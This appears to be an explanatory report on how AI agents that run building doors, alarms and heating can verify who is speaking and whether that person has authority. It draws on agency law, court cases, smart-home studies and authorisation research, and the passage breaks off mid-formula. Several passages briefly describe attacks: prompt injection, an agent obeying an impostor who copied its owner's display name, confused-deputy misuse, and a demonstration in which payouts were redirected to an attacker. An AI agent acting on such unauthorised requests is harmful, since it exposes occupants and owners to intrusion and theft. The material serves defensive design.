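# How AI agents that control buildings should verify who may command them

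## AI agents that operate doors, alarms and heating

An AI agent that controls a building is software that takes requests in ordinary language and carries them out on physical equipment, for example by releasing a door lock, switching an intruder alarm on or off, or turning up the heating. Most of these agents run on a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini. An agent that can operate physical equipment is called an embedded agent. Older automatic controls respond to timers, keypads and phone apps, but an embedded agent responds to requests in ordinary language from anyone who can get a message to it. Some of those people lack authority, meaning the right to give that particular instruction about that particular equipment at that time, yet their requests can look exactly like those of people who have it.

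### From a sentence to a lock

A language model is a neural network that developers train on very large amounts of text until it can predict, piece by piece, how a text continues. Further training teaches it to answer questions and follow instructions. By itself, the model only produces text. Developers turn it into an agent by connecting it to a program that gives the model a list of tools, which are operations the program can perform, such as reading a thermometer or releasing a lock. To use a tool, the model produces a tool call, which is text that names the tool and fills in the details. The program runs the call and adds the result to the model's input as text.

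Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez (2026), in *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents*, built an agent of this kind on Home Assistant, a popular free program for running smart homes. The model writes a line of reasoning, issues a call, reads the result and repeats these steps until the task is finished. In their example of a house with robot vacuum cleaners on different floors, the hard part is finding the right vacuum, since changing its status is trivial.

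In *SMH-Bench* (2026), a set of smart-home tests from the appliance maker Midea and four universities, a call consists of a device, a service it offers, and the arguments of that service. An agent asked to let someone in at the side of a building might call `side_door.unlock(seconds=10)`.

If a request is spoken, speech recognition usually turns it into text first, and the sound of the voice is lost unless a separate system compares it with voices on file. The program then assembles the model's input from the developer's standing instructions, the descriptions of the tools, the earlier conversation, the new request, and perhaps a calendar entry or work order that the agent has looked up. The model receives all of this as one run of text, which makes prompt injection possible, where someone places text in the input to make the model follow an instruction that nobody entitled to command the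 agent gave.

The model produces the call, and the program sends it over the network to the building's control software. The program also sends a credential, typically a token, which is a long secret string that identifies it as an approved program. The control software passes the command to a door controller, a small computer near the door. The controller switches the current to an electric lock so that the door can be opened for ten seconds. A sensor on the frame detects the opening, and the result passes back through the same systems to the model, which replies with something like "Done, the side door is unlocked."

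A request for heat follows the same route until the last step. The agent normally writes a new setpoint, the temperature to aim for, instead of moving the valve itself. A controller that continuously compares the setpoint with a thermometer then opens the valve a little further. A wrong command to open a door takes effect at once, but a room may take half an hour to warm up, so a wrong heating command can go unnoticed for a while.

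The simulator behind *SMH-Bench* checks every call to see whether the device offers that operation and whether the arguments have the right type and range. It rejects calls that fail and leaves the home unchanged. These checks would stop a request to heat the bedroom to 200 degrees, but not a stranger's request for 21, because none of them concerns who asked. The benchmark formally defines a task by five parts: the starting state of the home, the instruction, the dialogue so far, the user's remembered preferences and the goal. The definition doesn't include the speaker's identity. This is a reasonable simplification for a test of competence, but it shows how easily a description of the task can omit the speaker.

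Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez gave their agent a temporary token to simulate the access of a privileged user. An authorised user can cancel the token at any moment from the Home Assistant dashboard. Home Assistant can use such a token to identify calls from the agent, but the token alone cannot show whether the agent was acting for a resident or for a delivery driver shouting through the window.

### The building automation system

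In a house, the control software may be a single app. An office block has a building automation system, also called a building management system (BMS), which is the network of controllers, sensors and software that runs its lighting, its climate and often its doors. At the bottom are the sensors and the actuators, the parts that move something, such as valves, dampers, fans and locks. Above them are the controllers, each running a few pieces of equipment by simple fixed rules. Supervisory software at the top collects the readings, holds the schedules and displays the system to an operator. Engineers call each reading or setting a point, and a large building can have tens of thousands of them, according to Climate Control News' *Adding AI layer to BMS* (2026). Door access, intruder alarms and fire alarms often began as separate systems from separate suppliers, and installers later connected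 them to varying degrees.

Many devices on these networks carry out any well-formed command they receive without checking who sent it, which security engineers call trusting the network. This was sensible in 1995, when BACnet, the widely used common language for building controllers, was introduced. The wiring typically ran between locked plant rooms and had no internet connection, so anyone who could send a false command could also have turned the valve by hand. The controllers had little computing power to spare for cryptography. Buyers mainly wanted equipment from different makers to work together, and wanted a call-out engineer to be able to plug in a laptop and fix the boiler. A secure version of BACnet followed in 2019. It uses digital certificates to identify devices, so it can establish that a command came from the supervisory computer, but not which person was behind it.

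Many buildings still rely on older devices. A company might replace its laptops every four or five years, but boilers and air-handling units commonly run for twenty or more, and their controllers tend to stay as long as they work. Owners put off updating them because an update may require a contractor's visit and interrupt the heating. Errors are also easier to reverse in office computing. Staff can restore a deleted file from a backup, but they have no similar way to recover laptops stolen through an unlocked door or undo the damage from a frozen pipe that has burst. Refusing a command also has physical effects. An office system that locks out a suspicious user causes annoyance, whereas a building system that does the same could leave people without heating or unable to get through a door in an emergency. Factories and power plants have the same problem, so official guidance on AI in industrial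 control is relevant to buildings too.

The new AI products are mostly added on top of this old equipment. R-Zero, the company that Climate Control News describes, connects its AI platform to a building's existing management system and advertises that customers need not replace anything. It reports signing contracts for 5.5 million square feet in about three months. Where the underlying controllers carry out any well-formed command, the agent or the software around it must perform every check on who may request what.

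### What is in use in 2026

Household products are the furthest along. Google began introducing Gemini for Home, the successor to its Google Assistant, in the autumn of 2025. Keverenge (2026) reports in *Gemini for Home gets faster responses, smoother chats, and fixes* that it was still in early access in late November 2026. That month's update sped up common commands for lights and thermostats and fixed a bug that made the assistant lose track of which lights it had just turned off. Households will soon lose the choice between the two assistants. Schenck (2026) reports in *Google Assistant will stop working on smart speakers and displays* that Gemini will fully replace the older one on Google's home devices on 2 August 2027.

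Once a home switches to Gemini for Home, everyone in it can use the new assistant immediately, according to Google's *Learn about Gemini for Home voice assistant*. For spoken searches of camera history, the household's managers can either limit access to people whose voices the system recognises or include guests and children too. Google describes no such choice there for smart-home controls, and does not explain how the assistant handles a spoken request to unlock a door. Safeguards may exist, but the page does not mention any.

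A camera can trigger a command to the home without anyone speaking. In May 2026, Google let users build automations around whatever their cameras can recognise, according to its release notes (Google, 2026). The user describes an event in plain words, such as a delivery arriving or a particular red car entering the drive, and chooses what other devices should do when the camera sees it. If face recognition is on, the trigger can be a named person getting out of a car. The householder gives the instruction once, in advance, and it runs whenever the camera system classifies a scene as a match.

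Amazon's equivalent is Alexa+. Amazon (2026) says "hundreds of millions" of customers use its new Alexa experiences, and its latest Echo Dot speaker, which went on sale in October 2026 for $99.99, has a built-in hub that connects to lights, locks and thermostats. Three months earlier, Amazon released tools that let makers of smart-home devices connect more of their products' functions to the assistant (Mehrotra, 2026, *Alexa+ just quietly became way more useful*).

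Companies are introducing AI agents to commercial buildings more cautiously, at least where the agents would act by themselves. In October 2026 Honeywell, a major maker of building controls, launched Forge Cognition, a platform that puts AI agents on top of the systems that heat, cool, secure and power a building. It has manual, semi-autonomous and autonomous modes. In its announcement, Honeywell promised agents that can "autonomously coordinate actions across existing systems". But its chief technology officer, Suresh Venkatarayalu, told Lichtenberg (2026), in *Honeywell Technologies launches a 'brain behind the building' with Nvidia and Dell*, that the company had not opened up the autonomous mode. He expected people to stay in the loop for perhaps two to three years, after which customers would decide when to switch.

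The trial site was Voyager, a headquarters building of the chipmaker Nvidia with roughly 750,000 square feet and about 900 pieces of equipment under the agents' eye. By Venkatarayalu's account, 90 to 95% of the alarms from its security and door-access system were false, and eight or nine people per shift spent their time clearing them. The agents now sort real alarms from noise. Honeywell's figure is a cut of up to 90% in unnecessary alerts from the building management system. Operators can open each alarm and mark whether they agree with the sorting. So the agent only advises, but its advice affects which alarms get a person's attention first, and in a security system that is already a good deal of influence. (The project's other headline number, energy savings of close to 10%, is a potential that the companies have identified and not yet achieved.)

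General-purpose AI assistants can also connect to door-access systems through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of offering tools to a language model. Zapier's *Kisi MCP* connects AI tools to Kisi, a system that manages office doors. Its listed actions include creating an unlock schedule for a lock, creating an access link, adding a user and deleting somebody's access rights, but not unlocking a door immediately. Most of these actions change who can get in later, which can matter more than opening a door once, and a mistake may stay in place until somebody reviews the settings. Another supplier, Brivo, released an MCP connection in October 2026 that looks narrower. SecurityInfoWatch's *Brivo Introduces MCP Server for Security System Integrators* (2026) lists its uses as analysing customer accounts, monitoring the state of equipment and spotting business opportunities, all for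 the firms that install and maintain such systems.

Research prototypes let the agent do more, but keep it further from anything that could cause harm. Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez ran theirs on dummy devices and a few real ones, such as a smart light, and deliberately left out every critical device. They also blocked its access to the operating system and network settings. When they asked for those anyway, the agent searched for the information with its other tools and failed, because the software gave it no access. On 25 test scenarios about things going wrong, including power failures, disagreeing sensors and threats to life, no combination of model and method averaged above 49% on a score that penalises both missing and superfluous commands. The researchers chose the models partly for their low cost, and with so few scenarios the margins of error are wide, around ten points either way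 for the best result.

*SMH-Bench* tested 13 models on 1,100 tasks, all in simulation. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, completed 85.2% of them in its stronger set-up. It completed 94% of single, explicit commands but only 64% of tasks that called for a standing rule, such as turning on the stair lights whenever someone moves in certain rooms. Newer models probably do better, but this weakness matters for doors because an unlock schedule is a standing rule. Neither study put an agent in charge of a working lock or tested whether it could tell people entitled to command it from anyone else. Such experiments are scarce in real buildings, and most evidence on how agents handle authority comes from other settings, such as office software.

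### An invented office block

In a hypothetical four-storey office block, an embedded agent runs the doors, the intruder alarm and the heating. People reach the agent through a chat app, by email or through the intercom at each entrance. Other companies' software can also send it messages, and it reads the building's calendar and work orders.

The landlord owns the block and its equipment. A tenant company rents the offices, where its staff work and its property is kept. The landlord employs a facilities manager, who looks after the building day to day and contacts the agent most often. A heating contractor services the boiler under a contract with the landlord and sends whichever engineer is free. Cleaners come in the evening, when the offices are empty and the alarm would otherwise be on. Visitors come to see the tenant's staff and have no reason to go anywhere else. The fire service rarely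 comes, but when it does, it cannot wait for someone to look up a password.

Suppose an agent that controls a building's doors receives this message on a January evening: "Unlock the side door, the contractor is outside." The agent can do this with one tool call. The sender may be the facilities manager, someone else using the manager's phone, or a tenant's employee who lets visitors in at the front every day and has never had to ask whether they may also give access to the side door and the boiler room behind it. The request could also come from the person outside, speaking over the intercom. That person may be a heating engineer with a seven o'clock booking, an engineer from a firm whose contract the landlord ended last month, or a burglar. If the boiler has failed, keeping the door locked could lead to burst pipes by morning. What must be true, and what must the agent know, before it unlocks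 the door?

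## Identity, permission and authority

Four questions matter before an agent unlocks a door: who is asking, whether the agent can verify that, whether the system's rules let that person open the door, and whether that person has the right to have it opened. The answers usually agree, so a system that checks only one can appear to check all four, which causes problems when the answers differ.

### Four things that can come apart

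An identity is what distinguishes one person from everyone else in a given setting, such as a name on the landlord's staff list. Authentication is checking that a speaker or sender is who they appear to be. The *Glossary* in the digital identity guidelines of NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defines it more precisely as proving possession and control of something tied to an account, such as a password. If a thief picks up the facilities manager's unlocked phone and messages the agent from it, authentication can succeed even though the wrong person is using the phone.

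Permission is what the system's rules currently let a given identity do. Authority is the right to give the instruction, whether or not the rules record it correctly. Authority comes from employment contracts, leases, court orders and family arrangements. Somebody has to update the permissions database to reflect it, which takes time, and people sometimes forget to do it.

Suppose the landlord dismisses the facilities manager on Monday and nobody closes the manager's account until Friday. On Wednesday the former manager logs in and asks the agent to unlock the side door. Authentication succeeds and the account still has permission to open the door, but the former manager no longer has the authority to ask. Better authentication would not help, because a fingerprint reader would correctly identify the former manager too.

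The replacement manager, who starts on Tuesday, has the opposite problem, because they have full authority from the first morning but no account. The agent cannot authenticate them, so under its rules it refuses their request. This is usually a nuisance, but it could be serious if the boiler has failed.

A tenant on the second floor might ask the agent to open the door of a company on the third. The tenant is real and properly logged in, but has no authority over that door. The system will refuse only if its rules are written carefully enough. A rule that lets tenants open office doors, without specifying which ones, would give this tenant permission.

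The same gap exists in office software. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) reviewed 89 sources for *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* and concluded that an agent can hold a valid token and still lack the authority for a specific request. Official guidance is at an early stage. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) set out a possible NIST project in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* and asked the public how an agent could prove its authority to perform a specific action.

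### Authority as a relation

"Does the contractor have authority?" has no answer as it stands. Authority is a relation between a person, an action, a piece of equipment, a time and a purpose, and the question only makes sense once all five are filled in. For the invented office block, they might look like this:

| Person | Action | Equipment | Time | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facilities manager | Unlock doors, change schedules | Shared doors, boiler room, heating | While in the job | Running the building for the landlord |
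| Tenant's employee | Let in a visitor | Front door, the company's own floor | Office hours | The company's business |
| Heating engineer | Enter, adjust the boiler | Side door, boiler room, boiler | The seven o'clock booking | The repair on the work order |
| Cleaner | Switch the alarm off and on again | Alarm on the office floors | The evening shift | Cleaning |
| Visitor | Turn the heating up a little | The meeting room | During the meeting | Comfort |

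A person's authority can depend on the time, the purpose and the system involved, and changing any one of these can remove it. An engineer might be allowed to enter at seven this evening but not at seven tomorrow. A cleaner might be allowed to switch off the alarm to vacuum but not to let in a friend, and a visitor might have some authority over the heating but none over the doors.

When someone tells the agent that a contractor is outside, the agent should record the sender and the contractor separately. The contractor may have a genuine booking even if the sender is a tenant's employee with no authority over that door. The agent could then open the door because of the booking, but the employee's request would not be a further reason to open it.

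Purpose is the hardest entry to check. The agent can get the location from the lock and the time from a clock, but no sensor detects why somebody wants to go in, so it has to rely on indirect evidence, such as a work order that names the repair. Surapani and colleagues describe each request by a similar set of entries: the chain of people and programs behind it, the operation, its target, the details, the delegated scope, the time or session, and the evidence of where the request came from. Purpose is not a separate entry in their set, so the delegated scope has to cover it. That is probably enough for a database query, but permission to enter a room can depend on the reason. A facilities manager may enter a tenant's office to inspect a radiator, for example, but not to read the post.

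### The confused deputy

A program can cause harm by using its legitimate powers on behalf of someone who lacks them. *The Confused Deputy*, a 1988 paper by the software architect Norm Hardy, describes how this happened about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers.

Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that turns source code into a form the machine can run, in a directory called SYSX. Users could name a file in which the compiler would write debugging notes. The compiler also stored usage statistics for the company in SYSX, so the staff gave it a licence to write to any file in that directory, which also held the company's billing records. A user learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the destination for the notes. The operating system let the compiler open the file because the compiler had a licence, and the notes overwrote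 the billing records.

Every part had worked as designed. Hardy diagnosed the problem as a compiler that "serves two masters". It used the user's authority to write the notes and the company's authority to write the statistics, but had no way to indicate which it was using for a given file.

*Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) reduces the story to four conditions. Let U be a user, D the deputy, and (o, r) a right r over an object o, such as the right to unlock the side door. A confused deputy occurs when:

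1. U does not hold (o, r).
2. D holds (o, r).
3. U sends D a request.
4. As a consequence of the request, D exercises (o, r).

If the agent unlocks the side door at the request of a tenant's employee who has no rights over it, all four conditions of the definition hold. But they also hold when a receptionist buzzes in a visitor, since the visitor could not have opened the door and the receptionist could. The definition leaves out the tenant company, which told the receptionist to admit people with appointments. For buildings, a better test is whether anyone with authority over the door has approved such a request.

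An agent with a master credential, meaning one token that works on every door, is liable to become a confused deputy, a program that uses its own authority for someone who lacks it. The token does not show who made the original request, so the last check always succeeds. Unless other software intervenes, the only safeguard is the language model's refusal to make the call. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), developers generally do not train models to question a user's authority when they receive an instruction. An unauthorized request can therefore succeed even if nobody tricks the model. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives the example of an employee, logged in under their own name, who asks an agent for everyone's salaries. The agent can open the personnel database even though the employee cannot.

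In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) examined the public code of three common developer kits: LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and Stripe's kit for payment agents. All three let a developer choose which tools the model may use, but none checked by default whether a particular call, with its particular values, was allowed. In a demonstration with a mock shop, LangChain's normal process redirected the shop's payouts to an attacker's account. The equivalent for a building would be an agent with an `unlock` tool that accepts any door's name. Developers can add the missing check. The audit did not cover building software.

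Hardy's remedy was the capability, a key that both identifies one object and grants the right to use it. The user gives the compiler a capability for one file, and the compiler uses only that key to write the notes there. In the office block, an employee's request would arrive with a key for the front door. If the employee asked for the side door, the agent would have no suitable key, and the request would fail without anyone having to judge it. Tymshare had first tried letting the compiler declare whose authority it was using, but soon found applications that needed more than two authorities. An agent that serves a landlord, several employees and several contractors would have the same problem immediately. Capabilities do not stop the dismissed manager, whose old keys work until somebody cancels them.

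Language models may be worse deputies than compilers. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that engineers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, whereas language models are "inherently confusable" because they do not separate instructions from the other text they process. The article recommends that when a model handles text from someone, its powers should drop to that person's. An agent answering a stranger on the intercom could then request that the door be opened, but could not open it.

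### When may an agent rely on appearances?

The law of agency, which predates computers, governs claims to act for someone else. In this law, an "agent" is a person or organisation that acts for a principal. Kleinberger (2011) writes in a textbook on the subject that a machine or computer program cannot be an agent, so an AI agent does not qualify. But many of the people who contact a building's AI agent are agents in the legal sense. For example, the facilities manager acts for the landlord, and the engineer acts for the heating firm.

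The usual reference for American agency law is the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars. It distinguishes two kinds of authority. According to *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), a person has the first kind, actual authority, when they reasonably believe, from what the principal has said or done, that the principal wants them to act as they do. This includes authority for some actions the principal never spelled out. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) discusses someone with an urgent delivery and no instructions about the method, who likely had implied authority to choose FedEx's expensive option. By the same reasoning, an engineer whom the landlord has called to mend the boiler probably has authority to turn off the hot water for an hour.

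Apparent authority exists when a third party reasonably believes that someone has authority and can trace that belief to the principal's own words or conduct. Open Casebook's *Apparent Authority* (2025) contrasts this with actual authority, which depends on the agent's own reasonable belief, also traceable to the principal.

That condition rules out most of what makes a stranger convincing. *Apparent Agency*, a model jury instruction from the US Ninth Circuit, states that apparent agency "can never arise solely from the acts of the alleged agent". A man at the intercom may carry a tool bag, sound tired and name the correct make of boiler, but these create no authority because he supplied them all himself. A work order that the facilities manager entered for seven o'clock comes from the landlord's side. The AI agent may reasonably rely on it as evidence that the firm's engineer is allowed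 in, but must still find out whether the man outside is that engineer.

Apparent authority can also outlast actual authority. Under the Restatement, actual authority ends when the agent has notice that the principal has revoked it, but apparent authority continues until outsiders can no longer reasonably believe the agent has actual authority. Suppose the landlord ends the heating contract and tells the firm, but leaves it on the AI agent's list of approved contractors. The firm's engineer no longer has actual authority, but the landlord's failure to update the list still supports the appearance of it.

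An AI agent should not open the door to a former contractor just because he still appears on the access list. Apparent authority is mainly a legal rule about who bears the consequences of a misunderstanding, and the principal who caused it should often bear them. But if the contractor steals a tenant's laptops, the loss falls first on the tenant, who had no control over the list. The AI agent is also the landlord's equipment, and the landlord already knew that the contract had ended. The law therefore supplies a minimum. The agent should disregard an appearance of authority that cannot be traced to a principal, and treat one that can as a reason to check whether the authority is still current. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) proposes making each grant of authority verifiable, which would reduce the need to rely on appearances.

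The law allows for some emergencies. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that agency of necessity can arise without the principal's consent in narrow circumstances. A neighbour who finds water pouring through the ceiling might qualify, but merely describing a visit as urgent would not be enough.

### Landlords, police and former partners

The owner of a lock may have no right to open it, for example when a landlord has rented out the office behind it. The closest case in the sources is *Stoner v. California* (1964), in which a hotel's night clerk agreed to let police into a guest's room. The US Supreme Court held that the entry was improper because the right belonged to the guest, and nothing showed that the guest had authorised the clerk to waive it.

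Like the hotel clerk in *Stoner*, a building's AI agent can open every room, but that does not give it the right to decide who goes in. *Stoner* is about police searches and does not settle whether a landlord may send in a plumber, which usually depends on the lease. Sensible rules would therefore give tenants control of their own doors and list the landlord's rights of entry as exceptions, each with its own time and purpose.

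The U.S. Supreme Court took a more permissive view of appearances in *Illinois v. Rodriguez* (1990). In July 1985, Gail Fischer told Chicago police that Edward Rodriguez had beaten her and was asleep in what she called "our" apartment. She opened it with a key and let the officers in, and they found cocaine. Fischer had moved out almost a month earlier. Her name was not on the lease, she paid no rent, and she testified at trial that she had taken the key without Rodriguez's knowledge.

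The Court agreed that Fischer had no actual authority to let anyone in. But it held, six to three, that the entry would be lawful if the facts available at the time would have led a reasonably cautious person to believe she did. It sent the case back to the Illinois court to decide whether the officers' belief met that standard.

Fischer's authority rested largely on her own word and a key, which would be weak evidence in agency law. The Court could accept less because it was deciding a different question, whether the police had behaved unreasonably. The ruling may excuse an officer who enters by mistake, but it is not a reason for whoever controls a door to open it. They should be especially wary of a former partner who still has a working key or login.

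When the police ask an AI agent to open a home, the answer depends on whether they have a warrant. American law generally forbids them to enter a home without one, except with consent or in an emergency. A valid warrant gives them a court's authority to enter even if the occupant objects. The agent still has to establish that the warrant is genuine and covers this door, and even judges get the scope wrong. In one case, a warrant covered a whole floor when the police had grounds to search only one of its two apartments. Without a warrant, the agent should not consent on the occupant's behalf, just as a hotel clerk cannot consent to a search of a guest's room, but it can pass the request to the occupant. Other countries have different rules, and a system that serves several of them would need a person who knows the local ones.

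A former partner who moves out but keeps the account can still control the home's devices. A fact sheet from the California Senate describes doors, cameras and thermostats that abusers can still access after moving out. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 50* (2025), in force since January 2026, lets a survivor ask the company that manages the account to end the abuser's access. The company has two business days to do so or to explain how to reset the device without a password. It may not notify the abuser or require approval from anyone else with access.

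The survivor must supply evidence of the alleged abuse, such as a police report or a protective order, but no conviction is necessary. They must also show exclusive legal possession or control of the device. Amazon's *California Device Protection Request* page lists the same requirements. The law rightly gives possession priority over account ownership, but it doesn't cover separations without abuse or devices more than ten years old. Two business days is also a long time to wait when someone else can unlock the front door.

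### What people in shared homes want and do

Households rarely write down who may do what, so He, Golla and colleagues (2018) surveyed 425 people in the United States for *Rethinking Access Control and Authentication for the Home Internet of Things (IoT)*. Each participant was given one of 22 capabilities, such as playing music or seeing whether a door was locked, and said whether each of six kinds of people should be able to use it always, sometimes or never.

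On average, 93.5% of participants would always allow a spouse access, compared with 18.1% for visiting relatives, 10.3% for babysitters, 8.3% for an eight-year-old child and 0.7% for neighbours. The capability mattered as much as the person. Participants were relaxed about lights and music, but 76.8% would never let others delete the record of who had used a lock, and some would refuse even their spouse.

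Teenagers fell in between. Of the respondents, 39.7% would always allow a 16-year-old to do administrative tasks such as adding users and connecting devices, compared with 89.7% for a spouse. For online shopping, most chose "sometimes". This suggests that parents have authority over a teenager's use of the house, but that it shrinks as the teenager grows up. An agent could reasonably enforce a parent's rule against unlocking the door for friends, but it should hesitate to follow an instruction that would leave the teenager outside on a cold night.

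Weijia He and colleagues propose default rules, including one that visitors should never use locks, doors or cameras. Yet two thirds of the participants who considered answering the door would sometimes let a babysitter do it, for instance when a delivery arrives. A fixed default can't account for such circumstances, and most of the hard decisions depend on them. The figures are also less reliable than they look, because the study spread 425 people over 22 capabilities, or about 19 for each, and most were imagining devices and situations rather than reporting on their own.

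People were less strict in real homes. Zeng and Roesner (2019), in *Understanding and Improving Security and Privacy in Multi-User Smart Homes*, gave seven Seattle-area households, with 19 participants, an app that could restrict devices by person, role and location. It could also require a supervisor nearby or ask a more privileged user to approve a request. After about a month, only one household still had any restrictions on. The roommates who lived there had reserved their bedroom lights for themselves, and none of them had ever tried to control another's lights.

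The others mostly said that they trusted each other, or that being able to turn off a forgotten light from anywhere mattered more to them than the restrictions. The households were cooperative volunteers, and most of their devices were harmless. The study is therefore good evidence that families will not maintain elaborate rules for lamps, but it provides little evidence about locks or about homes where people are afraid of each other.

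A mother in the study discovered that her Amazon Echo bypassed the app's restrictions, and she used it to let her mother-in-law control the home without installing anything. Everyone was happy with the result in this case, but it bears directly on AI agents. The Echo was a confused deputy because it had its own access to the home and did not check who was speaking.

More recent research has looked at people with less power over the devices. In *These cameras are just like the Eye of Sauron* (2026), a study of domestic workers in Britain, one participant's father had bought the household's cameras and held the only administrator account. He thought he should control the cameras because he saw himself as the head of the family. Another participant described a home that ran on mutual trust and explicit consent. Both homes could have the same account settings, so an agent that read only the settings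 could not tell the homes apart.

### Should the account holder have the last word?

Most home systems treat whoever set up the account as the final authority, and there is a good case for this. Somebody has to be able to change the settings, and a company can check a password far more easily than it can judge a family quarrel or interpret a lease. Any procedure for overruling the account holder could also let an impostor pose as the rightful occupant and lock the real one out. California's law guards against that by requiring documents, but providing them takes time that a frightened person may not have.

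However, the account mostly records who installed the system. One woman in Zeng and Roesner's study gave her husband the app's "child" level of access because he had once accidentally paired some devices twice. This practical arrangement gave the system no information about who had more right to the house. The installer's choices also carry forward. According to Google's *Get started with Gemini for Home features*, opting in once covers every eligible device in the home, including those that people add later. In an unhappy household, the account holder is quite likely to be the person someone else needs protection from.

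Account ownership is therefore reasonable evidence of authority over routine matters, such as schedules, new devices and guests' access to the lights. It is much weaker evidence of authority to lock out a resident, open somebody else's private room or watch people without their knowledge. For these actions, an agent should look for evidence outside the account, such as a lease or a court order, or refer the matter to a person who can. In the office block, the landlord can avoid part of the problem by holding the main account as a company and giving the facilities manager a separate login. The landlord can then close that login when the manager leaves, without losing control of the building.

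## Proving who is speaking and on whose behalf

A separate login for the facilities manager helps only if the agent can tell that the manager is the one using it. None of the common proofs of identity, from the name on a chat message to a cryptographic signature, fully establishes that. When an engineer or another company's software makes the request, the agent also needs proof that someone with authority sent them.

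### What each kind of proof establishes

| Proof | What it establishes | What it leaves open | How it commonly fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display name | The name the sender chose to show | Who the sender is | Anyone can copy a name |
| Account login | Somebody passed the account's login check | Who is using the account now | Shared or stolen passwords, unlocked phones |
| PIN | Somebody knows the code | Which of the people who know it | Colleagues share it, strangers watch someone type it |
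| Possession of a phone or key | The object is near the door | Who has it, and whether they want the door open | Loss, theft, copying, signals relayed from a distance |
| Voice recognition | The sound resembles a voice on file | Whether that person is there and talking to the agent | Recordings and synthetic speech |
| Cryptographic signature | The holder of a secret key approved this exact message | Who controls the key, and whether they read the message | Stolen keys, software that signs automatically |
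| Second-channel confirmation | Somebody on a known route agrees | Whether that person still has authority | Outdated numbers, redirected calls, hurried approvals |

A display name proves almost nothing about who is speaking. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a study of AI agents, one agent obeyed an impostor who had copied its owner's display name. Chat services usually also attach a fixed account number to each message. The program around the language model should check that number and ignore the name.

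A login is better evidence, but people now give their logins to AI assistants. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from August 2026, warns that this has quickly become common and makes it hard to hold anyone accountable. If the manager's assistant logs in as the manager, the building's records will show that the manager unlocked the side door, even if the assistant decided to do it. NIST recommends giving each agent its own identifier and credentials, linked to the person who operates it.

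People share PINs even more freely. If all the evening cleaners use the same PIN, a correct entry shows only that one of them, or somebody they told, is at the keypad. Anyone nearby can also overhear a PIN spoken into an intercom.

The presence of a phone or key fob near a door does not show that its owner wants the door open. In *Smart Locks* (2016), Ho, Leung and colleagues examined five home locks, including August and Kevo. August could open automatically when the owner's phone came home. The researchers fitted it to a back door, and it unlocked in all ten trials when one of them came in through the front. Kevo opened at a touch if it detected an authorised phone outside. It stayed locked in all 60 attempts with the phone inside an ordinary apartment. But it opened in all ten trials with the phone in a room that extended past the front door, because its software treated that room as outside.

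A cryptographic signature is a string that software computes from a message and a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the signer had the secret key and that nobody has altered the message since it was signed. The signature is weaker evidence of who sent the message, because the key may be stored on a phone or held by an AI assistant that signs whatever it receives.

Second-channel confirmation means checking a request by a route the requester did not choose, such as calling a number already on file. If the man at the intercom offers his office's number, calling it may reach an accomplice. The number in the landlord's contract with the heating firm is much better, provided the contract is still in force.

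Several proofs can also fail together. A thief with the manager's unlocked phone may be able to send messages from the manager's chat account, open the door with an app and answer the agent's confirmation call. The agent would count three successful checks, but all three depend on the stolen phone. Calling the landlord would add a check that does not depend on it.

### Why a proof should cover one request

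Suppose somebody at the intercom asks the agent to open the side door, and the agent sends the manager's phone a prompt that reads "Approve sign-in?" The manager happens to be logging in to adjust the heating and taps yes, thinking the prompt is for that login. The agent has correctly identified the manager but has not obtained permission to open the door. The prompt should name the action, the door, the time and the person who will come in, and the approval should be valid only for that request.

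A signature can enforce this. For the contractor's visit, the manager's phone might sign a message with these entries: unlock, side door, ten seconds, between 18:55 and 19:15, request 4817. Before it releases the lock, the control software checks the signature, compares every entry with the command it is about to run, and checks that nobody has used number 4817 before. If somebody changes the door in the message, the signature no longer matches. A copy of the approval sent the next day fails because the approved time has passed and the number has already been used.

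People also approve things carelessly when they receive too many prompts. NIST compares this with "MFA bombing", in which an attacker who already has a password sends login prompts until the victim approves one to make them stop. A manager who is asked about every light switch could also start approving prompts carelessly, so the agent should ask only about requests that matter, such as those involving doors and alarms.

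An agent should not carry a successful identity check over into another conversation. For example, a manager might log in to the chat app in the morning to ask about the heating. That evening, a voice on the intercom says "it's me again" and asks the agent to unlock the side door. The login was for a different channel and a different action, and the speaker may well be a different person. Similarly, verifying one member of a group chat does not verify the others.

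Agents that keep notes can make this mistake without anybody intending it. An agent might summarise an intercom exchange as "the manager wants the contractor to use the side door" and leave out that nobody verified the speaker. A week later, the note reads like an instruction from the manager. *From Acoustic Sensing to Physical Actions* (Wang, Kang and colleagues, 2026), an October survey of security in AI agents that process sound, describes a design called PPMF that addresses this problem. PPMF stores the source of each memory separately from the summary, and restricts high-risk actions when the memories behind them came from sources without enough authority. Most such defences so far are for text, and researchers have hardly tested them on shared voice devices.

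*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* suggests giving an assistant separate credentials for separate settings, such as work and private life, so that services can reject an action that crosses between them. A building could likewise use separate credentials for heating and doors. The program should store the result of each check outside the conversation, along with the account, the channel, the actions covered and the expiry time. If the only record is a sentence in the conversation, anyone could write "identity already verified" and the model might act on it.

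### Voices at the intercom

A spoken request raises two questions before permission comes into it: who spoke, and whether they were speaking to the agent. Wang and colleagues write this as a short calculation. Let *x* be the sound, *c* the circumstances and *u* the requested action. The system estimates the speaker, *ŝ*, and the person or device they were addressing, *d̂*. A policy *P* then permits the action (1) or refuses it (0):

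(*ŝ*, *d̂*) = *G*(*x*, *c*)

*â* = *P*(*ŝ*, *d̂*, *u*, *c*)

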